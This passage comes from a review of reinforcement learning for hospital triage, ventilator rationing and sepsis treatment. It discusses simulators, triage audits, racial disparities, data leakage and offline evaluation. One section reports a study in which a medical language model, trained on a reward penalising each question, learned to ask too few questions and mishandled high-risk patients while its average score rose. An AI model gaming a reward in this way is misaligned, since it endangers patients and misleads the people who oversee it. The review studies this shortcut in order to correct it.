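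In the two busiest settings, patients arrive faster than the doctors can see them. Each patient needs about 21 minutes of a doctor's time for triage and evaluation, so nine arrivals an hour need 189 minutes, but three doctors supply only 180. The queue therefore grows for the whole fortnight whatever rule the department follows, which probably explains why the formula breaks down. A level 5 patient who has waited two days scores 28,800 points, which puts them ahead of any level 2 patient who has waited less than 87 minutes. A real hospital would call in more staff or divert ambulances, but the simulator allows neither.

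The comparison with "most urgent first" is puzzling. Patients at levels 1 and 2 make up 40% of arrivals, so even at ten arrivals an hour they need less than half of the doctors' time. A rule that always serves them first should seldom keep them waiting, yet it left 7% to 21% of them over the limit. Lee and Lee do not explain this result, so it is hard to credit the network with the whole difference between it and the rule.

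The network did not always achieve the lowest weighted waiting time, the measure it was trained to reduce. "Most urgent first" scored better at nine and ten arrivals an hour, and "shortest remaining treatment" scored better at ten. Lee and Lee point out that "most urgent first" hardly ever discharged a level 5 patient in these settings. Its level 1 and 2 patients also waited about seven times as long as the network's, so it probably scored better because the measure did not fully count patients still in the queue.

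The reward has a similar gap. Under Lee and Lee's definition, the program is penalized for a patient's wait only when it selects that patient, so it receives no penalty for patients it never selects. They report that the network did discharge patients at every level, but the reward doesn't guarantee this.

The simulated patients also keep the same urgency level however long they wait, so the experiment can measure delay but not deterioration or death in the waiting room.

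### Rationing ventilators

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2023) simulated a ventilator shortage using real patients' records. The records covered 11,773 intensive-care admissions to one American health system between March 2020 and January 2023, and all of the patients had received a ventilator. The researchers trained on the first 5,455 admissions, chose settings on the next 1,047 and tested on the last 5,271.

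Each simulated day, about 12 new patients need a ventilator. If there are too few ventilators, the policy decides who gets one. Patients who get a ventilator follow the course in their record, day by day, until they leave intensive care or die. Patients who do not get one die immediately. In the main experiment, nobody loses a ventilator to a new patient.

The reward is +1 for each patient discharged alive and −1 for each death, with a penalty of 0.1 for each ventilator in use. The penalty discourages the network from keeping ventilators occupied for long periods.

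The difficulty for Q-learning is the number of possible actions. With 100 beds and a yes-or-no decision for each, there are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and an ordinary deep Q-network would need a separate output for each one. Li and colleagues instead had the network output two numbers per patient, one for giving that patient a ventilator and one for not doing so. The Q-value of a whole allocation is the sum:

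$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T(s)_{i,a_i}$$

Here *T*(*s*)<sub>*i*,1</sub> is patient *i*'s number with a ventilator and *T*(*s*)<sub>*i*,0</sub> is the number without one. To find the best allocation, the program subtracts the second number from the first for each new patient and gives the free ventilators to the patients with the largest differences.

Suppose two ventilators are free and three patients need one. The patients' values are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 with a ventilator, and −1 each without. A ventilator therefore adds 1.8, 1.3 and 0.6 respectively, so the first two patients get the ventilators, and the allocation is worth 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1. Choosing any other two patients would give a lower total.

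The network is a transformer, the design behind modern language models. It processes all the patients together, so one patient's numbers can depend on who else is in the unit. A sum of these numbers still cannot express every interaction, for example that treating either of two patients is worthwhile but treating both is not. To check how much this matters, Li and colleagues compared their design with an ordinary deep Q-network on very small units. In units with up to 12 beds, the two saved similar numbers of patients. With 14 to 18 beds the transformer saved more, and with 20 the ordinary network no longer fitted on one graphics processor.

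The main results are for a supply of 40 ventilators, and peak demand in the test period was 85. Survival is on a scale where 100% means as many survivors as there would be with no shortage, and 0% means none. The other columns give the percentage of patients needing a ventilator who received one.

| | Survival | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| Youngest first | 77.2 | 81.7 | 72.9 |
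| Organ-failure score | 80.9 | 73.6 | 79.1 |
| Score plus chronic illness and age | 82.0 | 74.3 | 78.8 |
| Q-network | 84.8 | 72.5 | 84.5 |
| Q-network with fairness term | 85.4 | 80.0 | 82.8 |

The best existing protocol combines a score for failing organs with points for severe chronic illness, and breaks ties by age. Maryland and Pennsylvania have used protocols of this type. For every 1,000 patients who would have survived with enough ventilators, the fairer network saved about 34 more than this protocol did.

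Part of the gain comes from turnover. With the same number of machines, the network gave ventilators to 82% of patients, against 76% under the lottery, so it must have favoured people who would not need them for long. Predicting each patient's prospects also helps. When Li and colleagues trained a network to rate each patient without regard to the others, it reached 83.4%, already above the best protocol, so considering patients jointly accounts for only part of the improvement.

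A rule built for one group of patients may not suit another. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues derived simple decision trees from data on 807 Covid patients in the Bronx in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021). In their simulation with 180 ventilators, the New York State guideline led to about 40 more deaths than an ample supply would have, and first come, first served led to 42 more. A tree that used only the organ-failure score reduced the excess to 31, and the best policy they could compute without requiring a readable rule reduced it to about 26. The tree achieved most of the best policy's improvement over the guideline, and doctors could read it and the public could debate it.

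Li and colleagues tried a tree from that research on their own patients, only 12% of whom had Covid. Its survival figure was 76.2%, barely better than the lottery's. Their own network has not been tested in an equivalent way, because its training and test patients came from the same health system. It also consists of 85 separate networks, one for each possible number of ventilators.

### Putting fairness into the reward

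Without a fairness term, the network saved more lives than any protocol but gave ventilators to White patients far more often than to Black patients. One possible reason is that White patients in the data needed ventilators for 4.3 days on average and Black patients for 5.9, so prioritising patients with shorter ventilator use would favour White patients. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hispanic patients needed ventilators longest, at 6.5 days, and 81.7% still got one.

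Li and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the mix of patients receiving ventilators departs from the mix of patients needing them:

$$\sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is group *k*'s share of the patients who have needed a ventilator so far, and *q<sub>k</sub>* is its share of those who received one. The penalty is zero when the shares match. The researchers multiplied it by 1,000, which sets how much fairness counts relative to survival. At the unequal rates in the table, the network would lose about 1.4 points a day, compared with 2 points for each patient who dies instead of surviving.

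They tried several multipliers and reported the last one before survival began to fall. At 1,000,000, the network equalised the groups largely regardless of how many lives were saved. The choice of multiplier is a moral one, so no calculation can settle it.

Adding the fairness term did not appear to reduce survival, which rose slightly from 84.8% to 85.4%. A network trained only to save lives should save at least as many as one that also has a second goal, so the first network had most likely not found the best policy available to it. The apparent lack of a trade-off may therefore reflect imperfect training, and a better-trained network might show one.

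The penalty also measures fairness only by how often each group gets a ventilator, not by how many in each group survive. Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, found that the two can diverge. They simulated several protocols on 3,707 admissions in Rochester, New York, with one ventilator for every two patients. New York's protocol gave ventilators to racial groups at almost equal rates and saved about 13 more lives per 1,000 patients than a lottery, but it saved fewer Hispanic patients than any of the other protocols. Giving priority by age saved about 29 more per 1,000 than the lottery, but it gave ventilators to 60% of Black, 65% of Hispanic and 47% of White patients.

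Even the direction of the disparity depends on the hospital. In Rochester, every protocol except the lottery favoured Black and Hispanic patients, who were younger on average and had lower organ-failure scores. But *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* reports that, among 498 intensive-care patients elsewhere, Black patients were more likely to be assigned to the lowest priority group. A fairness term tuned on one hospital's patients would therefore need to be checked again at another hospital.

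### If refusal does not always mean death

In Li and colleagues' main simulation, every patient who goes without a ventilator dies. The researchers acknowledge that this may be too pessimistic, and in an appendix they lower the probability of death in steps from 1 to 0.1.

| Probability of death without a ventilator | Best existing protocol | Q-network with fairness term | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
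| 1 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 90.9 | 92.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 0.2 |

The first row should match the main result but instead matches a separate experiment in which the hospital reassigned ventilators every day, taking them from some patients to give to others. The appendix thus seems to change two assumptions at once, reassignment and the death rate. Allowing reassignment alone cuts the network's lead from 3.4 points to about 2.

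The probability of death is a matter of judgement. The doctors who worked with Grand-Clément and colleagues estimated it at 0.90 to 0.95, and in that range the network still leads by about two points.

A more serious problem is that the appendix uses the same probability for every patient. A ventilator does the most good for the patient whose chances it improves most, who is not necessarily the patient most likely to survive. Suppose patient A has a 90% chance of surviving with a ventilator and 60% without, while patient B has 60% with and 5% without. Giving it to A yields 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 expected survivors, and giving it to B yields 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20. In a simulator where everyone without a ventilator dies, those totals would be 0.90 and 0.60, so the network would learn to choose A.

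Lowering the probability of death for everybody does not correct this. In Grand-Clément and colleagues' simulator, a patient who misses out dies with probability *p*, and otherwise does as well as they would have done on the ventilator. If *s* is the chance of survival with a ventilator, the chance without one is (1 − *p*)*s*, and the benefit is

$$s - (1-p)s = ps$$

Because *p* is the same for everyone, ranking patients by benefit gives the same order as ranking them by *s*, so Patient A still comes first.

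The missing information is how each kind of patient would fare without a ventilator. Li and colleagues could not have learned this from their data, because every patient in it had one. They also trained a version of the network on a fixed set of decisions made by an existing protocol, and it did about as well (85.3%). They describe this as a foundation for safe deployment early in a crisis, but it doesn't show that the network could learn safely from a hospital's own records. The protocol had made those decisions inside the simulator, where going without a ventilator was always fatal.

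### Learning when to stop asking

Simulators can also test how an agent gathers information. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained MedGemma, a small medical language model, on three invented tasks. In the diagnostic task, an adult arrives with chest or abdominal pain and a hidden level of risk. The agent can ask about any of 18 findings, each present or absent, and must then commit to one of five actions, from routine care to emergency treatment.

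The reward is the utility of the chosen action for a patient at that risk level, minus 0.03 for every question. For example, an action with a utility of 0.90 after three questions gives a reward of 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. The researchers set the utilities by hand. Since they also knew every probability in the simulator, they could calculate the best possible policy exactly. That policy asks 3.9 questions on average.

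Murphy and Saenz had their model attempt each case eight times, then made the choices in the better-scoring attempts more likely, rather than using Q-learning. Like the Babylon agent, the model had to decide whether to ask another question or answer now. The Babylon agent's stopping rule pushed it towards asking too many questions, whereas this model asked too few.

In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the best policy asks about four findings and orders emergency treatment, which earns a reward of 0.83. After training on the reward above, the model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital without emergency treatment, which earned 0.17.

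That is a bad result for the patient but has little effect on the model's average reward. Only 2 of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so losing 0.66 on each lowers the average by 0.022, which is less than asking every patient one more question would lower it. A model can therefore raise its average reward by asking fewer questions, even if the results are disastrous for a few patients.

To counter the shortcut, Murphy and Saenz gave extra credit during training for informative questions. The credit is the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the patient's risk level, multiplied by a coefficient λ. If a patient is equally likely to be at low or high risk and an answer changes the odds to 90:10, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. With λ = 0.2, the credit is about 0.07, more than the 0.03 deducted for asking the question. All the scores below exclude this credit, so a model couldn't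 score well just by collecting it.

| Diagnostic task | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Moderate-risk cases solved | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Original reward only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| With credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Asking and deciding trained separately | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

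A case counts as solved if at least one of twelve attempts came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward. This measures whether the model can find a good approach, and a model that solves a case may still fail the other eleven attempts.

Under the original reward, the average score rose but the high-risk score fell. Crediting informative questions returned the high-risk score to its starting level, but the model still asked only about half as many questions as the best policy. The high-risk column covers only two patients, too few to measure the danger it illustrates. The moderate-risk column, with 35 patients, is better evidence that the credit helped. The rows for these two rewards average three training runs each, and the other rows come from one run each.

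The last row shows a model that the researchers trained to gather information in one phase and to decide in another. At an earlier point in training, it scored 0.248 on the high-risk cases, the best result of all. However, the researchers had chosen that point by looking at the test cases, and the advantage had disappeared by the end of training. The model also asked low-risk patients far more questions than necessary.

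A second task, with slightly more high-risk cases (7 out of 60), supports the finding about the shortcut. The model had to decide whether to renew a prescription, and it had first learned from worked examples to check for dangers such as failing kidneys. Reinforcement learning on the original reward then raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431, but the number of questions it asked fell from 2.8 to 1.3 and its high-risk score fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Crediting informative questions hardly helped here, and the final high-risk score was 0.043.

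The right amount of credit also varies by task. In the third task, choosing a dose of blood thinner, a useful question reduced entropy by about 0.33, so λ must be at least 0.03 ÷ 0.33, or roughly 0.09, for the credit to offset the 0.03 penalty for asking. The results fit this estimate. The best policy asks about 2.8 questions, and the model asked 1.2 with λ at 0.03, 2.7 at 0.1 and 4.1 at 0.2. But at 0.1 the average reward was slightly lower than before training, so the model was not making better decisions even though it asked a sensible number of questions.

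Murphy and Saenz note that an entropy-based reward gives credit for reducing uncertainty even when the answer would not change the decision. It can also penalise a valuable question. If a patient looks routine and one answer suggests an emergency, the agent may become less certain, and the question then earns negative credit.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably fix gaps in the examples a model had learned from, either. When the researchers removed 70% of the high-risk examples from a model's initial training, it scored −0.285 on the test's 14 high-risk cases, despite a good overall average. Further training that rewarded informative questions raised that score to 0.092. But the share of high-risk cases the model could solve in twelve attempts fell from 100% to 14%, and its overall average fell too.

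Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, taught a language model when to stop without penalizing it for asking questions. In simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, they looked for the answer that raised a separate model's diagnostic success rate by at least 50 percentage points. They then replaced that last question with a less useful one. The model learned to stop after the original conversation and to continue after the altered one. Since the two differ only in their final exchange, the model could not succeed by counting questions.

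An ordinary fine-tuned model seemed to become more likely to stop asking questions as a conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. The model trained on matched pairs tended to stop once the patient had given the decisive answer, and it also did better on skin conditions, which its training had not focused on. These were small tests with simulated patients, and only 51 conversations contained a clear best moment to stop. To succeed, the models also had to name the disease, which a triage nurse doesn't need to do.

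Conversations grew longer when Liu, Qu and colleagues added reinforcement learning, but shorter in Murphy and Saenz's main experiments. The rewards may explain the difference. Liu, Qu and colleagues rewarded the model for correctly judging whether it knew enough and did not penalize it for asking questions. In four-fifths of their training examples, the correct decision was to continue the conversation.

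### What the simulator has to assume

In a simulator, researchers can change one number in the reward, hold everything else fixed and see how the policy changes. This let Murphy and Saenz trace the shortcut to the reward. They could also measure how far each model fell short of the best possible policy, which can't be determined from hospital records. If a reward encourages dangerous behaviour in such a simple setting, there is reason to suspect it would do so in a more complicated one.

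A simulator's designers specify how each decision affects the patient. Running more simulations makes the estimates more precise, but it does not make the designers' assumptions more accurate.

Even a simulation with more realistic patients may not show whether delays harm them. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) uses a model that generates each patient's course through intensive care instead of replaying a record. One experiment follows 128 patients for a week and compares doing urgent tasks first with doing all tasks in the order they arise. For that comparison, the researchers switched off the link between care and the patient's condition and replayed the same patients under both rules. The experiment can therefore show which tasks wait longer, but a delay in it can't make a patient sicker.

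To estimate that effect, researchers need real patients who received different decisions in similar circumstances, and a record of what happened to them.

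## Studies of hospital records: how good the recorded decisions are, and what has been learned from them

Hospital records describe real patients, the decisions staff made about them and what happened afterwards, all of which must be invented for a simulator. A program that learns triage from these records learns from the staff's mistakes as well as their good decisions, so it matters how often the staff were right.

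### An audit of five million visits

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente, a health system in northern California. By the researchers' definition, nurses chose the wrong triage level in 32.2% of visits, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%.

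Five million charts were too many to read by hand, so five emergency doctors and three emergency nurses wrote rules for a computer to apply. The rules are based on the care each patient later received. In the table below, an *immediate* intervention is a lifesaving step taken within an hour of arrival, such as a breathing tube, a transfusion or a transfer to intensive care. An *urgent* intervention is one of those steps taken later in the visit, or a treatment from a second list that includes some emergency drugs. Two further lists of lesser interventions count only against a triage rating of level 4 or 5.

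| Level the nurse chose | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (impossible) | fewer than two kinds of resource and no immediate or urgent intervention |
| 2 | an immediate intervention | fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | an immediate or urgent intervention | fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | two or more kinds of resource, any listed intervention, or a hospital admission | no resources |
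| 5 | any resource, any listed intervention, or a hospital admission | (impossible) |

The clinicians then reviewed 200 randomly chosen records without seeing the computer's results, and agreed with them 96% of the time. Because the same eight clinicians had designed the rules, this agreement shows that the computer applied their standard correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the standard reflects true urgency.

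The standard also relies on hindsight. Under the Emergency Severity Index, level 2 is for patients in danger, however few tests they need. If a nurse reasonably suspects something dangerous and a single kind of test rules it out, the standard counts the patient as overtriaged. The hospital's records did not list specialist consultations consistently, so the researchers left them out of the resource count. A suicidal patient who saw a psychiatrist and needed nothing else would probably count as overtriaged at level 2.

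Sax and colleagues also report a narrower count of "meaningful" errors. They counted overtriage as meaningful if a patient at level 2 or 3 used no resources, which happened in 7.0% of visits. Meaningful undertriage, which mainly involved patients at level 3 or 4 who needed an immediate or urgent intervention, occurred in 1.1%. By this count, about one visit in twelve had a triage error, compared with one in three under the broader definition.

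But the undertriage figure is small mostly because few patients are critically ill. Of the patients who needed an immediate or urgent intervention, nurses had put only 65.9% in level 1 or 2. Level 4 included stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and level 3 included patients in septic shock who needed a breathing tube.

Some of the undertriaged patients were placed only one level too low. Among patients who had an immediate intervention, 60.9% counted as undertriaged, but most of these were at level 2, and only 14.1% of the whole group were at level 3 or a less urgent level. In the later study of brain bleeds, aortic tears and heart attacks, Sax and colleagues classed 2,175 patients as undertriaged, of whom at least 939 had been at level 2. A heart-attack patient who reached the catheter laboratory within an hour counted as undertriaged unless the nurse had chosen level 1.

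When two of the researchers read a sample of charts in that study, they agreed with fewer than half of the overtriage labels. Some patients had rightly been assigned level 1 but left for definitive treatment so fast that they received little care in the emergency department, so the computer labelled them as overtriaged. The researchers dropped all patients with that label from the analysis. These patients made up only 2% of an unusual group, so the failure is weak evidence about overtriage in general, but it affected some of the sickest patients.

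Triage was less accurate for children by this standard. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) applied similar rules at the same 21 departments. According to MDedge, nurses correctly triaged 34.1% of more than a million visits, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%.

### Differences between groups of patients

Error rates in these records differ by race. At Kaiser, nurses undertriaged 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of White patients. After adjustment for age, vital signs, hospital and other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients. They also had a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage, so nurses seem to have rated them less accurately in both directions.

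In *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed 389,835 visits to one Boston hospital from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public dataset that researchers can use to train triage programs. They matched patients on what the nurse could have known, including the complaint, pain score, vital signs and means of arrival, and compared how often nurses chose level 1 or 2.

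The odds of an urgent rating were 24% lower for Black patients than for White patients, 21% lower for Hispanic patients and 11% lower for Asian patients. They were 16% higher for men than for women. If nurses rated 40 of 100 White patients urgent, for example, odds 24% lower would mean they rated about 34 of 100 comparable Black patients urgent.

This comparison cannot establish which group the nurses rated correctly. Matching may also have missed real differences between patients, and the researchers had no insurance details for most visits. The Kaiser researchers judged correctness partly by the care patients later received, which may be unequal too. Coggan and colleagues found that Black patients had 26% lower odds of admission than White patients, even after adjustment for triage level, later vital signs and the severity of the diagnosis. If a nurse assigns level 4 to a patient who needs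 a hospital bed, and the doctors then wrongly send that patient home, the patient could count as correctly triaged under the Kaiser rules. Such an audit will tend to miss undertriage in any group that also receives too little treatment.

The two studies are less consistent with the research on undertriage of older people that the Emergency Nurses Association cites. At Kaiser, patients aged 80 and over had a 34% lower adjusted risk of undertriage than those under 30, and in Boston their odds of receiving an urgent rating were about twice as high. Different definitions of error may explain some of the difference. A hospital would need to audit its own records before deciding which biases to correct.

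### What imitation would copy

A program that imitated the Kaiser nurses perfectly would put 61.4% of patients at level 3 and repeat every mistake in the audit. A real program would average out one-off mistakes but reproduce the habits that many nurses share.

Overall agreement with the nurses is a poor measure of success with hospital records, as it was with written cases, because it barely drops when a program misses the rare levels. Only 0.6% of the Kaiser visits were at level 1, so a program that never chose level 1 would lose at most 0.6 percentage points of agreement, but it would fail every patient who needed immediate lifesaving treatment.

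Error rates also differed across the 21 Kaiser departments, threefold for undertriage and two-and-a-half-fold for overtriage. A program trained on the pooled records would learn a blend of local habits, but if it were also given the hospital's name, it could learn each department's habits separately, including the bad ones.

Coggan and colleagues warn that programs trained on such data could reproduce its disparities. Leaving race out of the inputs only partly prevents this. Two patients whose entries differ only in race would then get the same triage level, but the program could still use entries that tend to differ between racial groups, such as language or neighbourhood.

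Records can also help a program do better than the nurse. At Kaiser, patients taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, another diabetes drug that can cause low blood sugar, had a 30% higher risk of undertriage. Concentrated glucose accounted for about half of the visits in which a level 3 patient turned out to need an urgent drug. The hospital often knows about a diabetes prescription before the patient arrives, and Sax and colleagues suggest flagging it for the nurse. A program that only imitated past triage levels would not learn to rate these patients as more urgent.

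### Information from after triage

Hospital records mix what the nurse knew at triage with what staff found out later. If the later information gets into the training data, a problem known as *leakage*, the program seems to predict well in testing but fails in real triage, when that information does not yet exist.

Suppose a woman arrives feeling weak and feverish, and the nurse puts her at triage level 3. Two hours later a doctor completes the emergency note, which describes septic shock and a transfer to intensive care. A program that reads this note will easily "predict" that she was critically ill. The note may also describe her arrival differently from how the nurse saw it, because the doctor wrote it knowing the diagnosis.

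Coggan and colleagues dealt with this by separating the variables according to when they became available. They adjusted the analysis of triage ratings only for information available at triage. In the analysis of admissions, they also adjusted for the nurse's triage rating, vital signs from the rest of the visit and a severity score based on the final diagnosis.

A field can leak the outcome less obviously than a diagnosis does. In MIMIC-IV-ED, insurance status, marital status and primary language came from the inpatient record, so they existed only for visits that ended in admission. A program given the insurance field could learn that a blank means the patient went home. Missing measurements carry information too. A nurse may skip a vital sign that does not seem worth checking, so Coggan and colleagues recorded when staff had skipped one.

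The remedy is to rebuild each record as it stood at the minute of triage, using the time staff entered each item rather than the time the event took place. Even then, the dataset may be unrepresentative because of the patients it leaves out. Coggan and colleagues excluded 8.3% of visits because of missing or incomplete data, and note that people with some conditions may bypass triage.

### The AI Clinician

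The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, is the best-known program that learns from patients' outcomes instead of imitating clinicians. It recommends treatment for adults in intensive care with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Although it doesn't do triage, many later studies of learning from hospital records have borrowed its design.

*An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2020) built its dataset the same way. Each patient's data run from 24 hours before the presumed start of sepsis to 48 hours after it and contain 48 variables, including age, chronic illness, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment received. Where a measurement was missing, the researchers carried the last one forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps with values from similar patients.

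The decision problem has three parts:

- The state summarises the patient's condition over four hours. Komorowski and colleagues sorted these summaries into clusters of similar patients, so the program could use a table of values and did not need a neural network.
- The action is a dose of intravenous fluid combined with a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each has five dose ranges, which gives 25 combinations.
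- The reward depends on whether the patient was still alive after 90 days.

A patient with data for the full 72 hours has 18 decisions, one for each four-hour step. The program must learn which of them helped from a single outcome, whether the patient survived or died.

On average, the learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians had given. Patients died less often when their clinicians' doses had matched the policy's recommendations. The review *Precision medicine in sepsis* points out that this association does not show that following the policy would improve survival. Patients who are recovering need little treatment, so the clinician's dose and the policy's may well both be low. Patients who keep getting worse may end up on doses that the policy would not have recommended, and many of them die whatever the dose. The review proposes testing any treatment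 recommendation of this kind in randomised comparisons.

### Objections to the design

Whether a patient survives 90 days can depend on many things unrelated to the fluids given in the first three days. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the sepsis dataset. On clinical advice, they replaced 90-day survival with survival to the end of the hospital stay to tie the outcome more closely to the treatment.

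They removed one of the state variables, the amount of fluid the patient had received in the same four hours, because it leaked part of the action the program is supposed to choose. They also excluded patients whose records had gaps, because the original data preparation had treated the entries on either side of a gap as consecutive steps.

Another problem with clustering is that each cluster still mixes somewhat different patients, as *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) acknowledges of its own clusters. An unusual patient goes into the nearest cluster, even if most of its members are very different, and receives the treatment that suits them. The study notes that a neural network, which avoids fixed clusters, is unlikely to do well with unusual patients either.

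Sometimes doctors do the right thing for a reason missing from the program's data. When a patient is dying and the family agrees to comfort care, staff stop the drugs that support blood pressure. A program may learn from this that very sick patients should have their treatment withdrawn, and recommend withdrawing it from someone who could be saved. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, presented in November 2026, calls this error "toxic mimicry" and argues that standard evaluation measures cannot detect it. Triage records pose a similar problem, because a frail patient with an agreed limit on treatment may look like any other very sick patient who waited.

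The four-hour step is a further simplification. Doctors adjust vasopressors far more often, and grouping the data into four-hour steps hides whether a drop in blood pressure came before or after a change of dose. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) compared shorter steps with the usual four hours and found that steps of one or two hours did best overall. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports a simulated trial in which policies trained on evenly spaced steps adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular times. Testing the policies on old records did not reveal this weakness if the records had been divided into the same even steps.

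### Moving from intensive care to the emergency department

These problems get worse when the same design is used in the emergency department. In the Boston data, half of the patients who went home left within five hours, so with a four-hour step a typical visit would include only one or two decisions.

Most of the values in the state would also be missing at triage. Intensive-care patients have frequent blood tests and continuous monitoring, while a triage nurse has only the patient's complaint, a first impression and perhaps one set of vital signs. Filling in dozens of missing values from patients judged similar would leave the program acting largely on guesses.

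Even the choice of patients depends on later information. The sepsis dataset identifies its patients from antibiotic prescriptions and laboratory cultures, which clinicians order after they suspect an infection. At triage, nobody has yet decided who has sepsis. A program trained only on confirmed cases has not been trained to distinguish them from the much larger number of people with a fever and a minor illness.

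### Conservative Q-learning

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, warn that a program trained on records could make harmful recommendations if it strays beyond clinical expertise. Conservative Q-learning is a widely used response. It marks down the value of actions that are rare in the data. For a single decision in one kind of patient, the program chooses its Q-values to make this total as small as possible:

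$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a b(a)\,\bigl[Q(a)-y(a)\bigr]^2 \;+\; \alpha\Bigl[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(a)} - \sum_a b(a)\,Q(a)\Bigr]$$

Here *b*(*a*) is the share of such patients for whom clinicians took action *a*, and *y*(*a*) is the value the records suggest for it. The first part is the ordinary squared error. The second part grows when the program gives high values to actions the clinicians seldom took, and α sets how much that counts. (In this formula α is not the learning rate.) At the minimum,

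$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left[\frac{p(a)}{b(a)} - 1\right], \qquad p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')}}$$

Each action *a* gets a share *p*(*a*), which is larger when its Q-value is higher. The action's Q-value falls if *p*(*a*) is larger than the share of patients who actually received that action.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the values estimated from the records for a certain kind of patient are 0.80 for immediate treatment and 0.60 for waiting. If clinicians treated half of these patients immediately, the values change only slightly, to 0.79 and 0.61, and the program recommends immediate treatment. If clinicians treated only 5% immediately, the values become 0.14 for immediate treatment and 0.63 for waiting, so the program recommends waiting.

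This markdown is sensible if the 0.80 came from a few patients who happened to do well, but harmful if immediate treatment really is better and clinicians have been neglecting it. The formula gives the same markdown in both cases because it uses only the share of patients who received each action. With α fixed, 5 patients out of 100 and 5,000 out of 100,000 lead to the same markdown, although 5,000 patients are much better evidence.

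The method discourages a program from departing from customary decisions, which does not necessarily make it safe for patients. If nurses routinely undertriage one group, the correct level will be rare in that group's records, and the method will lower the value it assigns to that level. The method also cannot correct a bad reward or supply facts missing from the record. Because it compares actions within one kind of patient, it does not detect when a patient is unlike anyone in the data.

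Another approach is to train the program repeatedly on random resamples of the records and distrust any value that varies a lot between resamples. The 2021 sepsis study did this, but notes that if the original records contain a bias or a coincidence, most of the resamples will too, and the program will be consistently wrong. It concludes that offline training data must include enough examples of clinicians taking different actions.

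### Random doses that beat the doctors

Luo and colleagues tested how much of the reported success in this field depends on how it is measured. They ran more than 17,000 evaluations on the sepsis data, using several learning methods, three rewards and a range of estimators, which are formulas for judging a policy from old records. They also included five naive policies that no doctor would follow, such as choosing doses at random.

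The table shows some of the results for a reward based on NEWS2, a score for abnormal vital signs. Values closer to zero are better. The last column measures agreement with the doctors' doses on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Value, weighted importance sampling | Value, doubly robust estimator | Agreement with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded treatment | −4.39 | | |
| Naive policy labelled "weight" | −3.78 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
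| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 | 0.31 |

Under the first estimator, random doses scored higher than the doctors, imitation and conservative Q-learning. The deep Q-network scored near the top, but so did a naive policy that almost never agreed with a doctor. Under the second estimator, conservative Q-learning again scored lower than random doses.

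Random doses of powerful drugs are very unlikely to be better than doctors' doses, so the estimates are probably wrong. Luo and colleagues recommend testing naive policies as a routine check for this reason. If an estimator scores random treatment above doctors' treatment, a good score for a learned policy from the same estimator is weak evidence that the policy is good. If the researchers had tested only the deep Q-network, its score of −3.79 against the doctors' −4.39 would have looked like a success.

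The methods agreed with doctors about as much as expected. Conservative Q-learning stayed about as close to the doctors' doses as imitation did. The deep Q-network, which had no constraint keeping its choices close to the data, agreed with the doctors less often than random doses did.

The ranking of the methods also depended on the reward. The deep Q-network won the most comparisons under the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning won the most under a reward for survival. Under a reward based on organ failure, imitation won more often than any of the reinforcement learning methods. A study that tested only one reward could have reached any of these conclusions.

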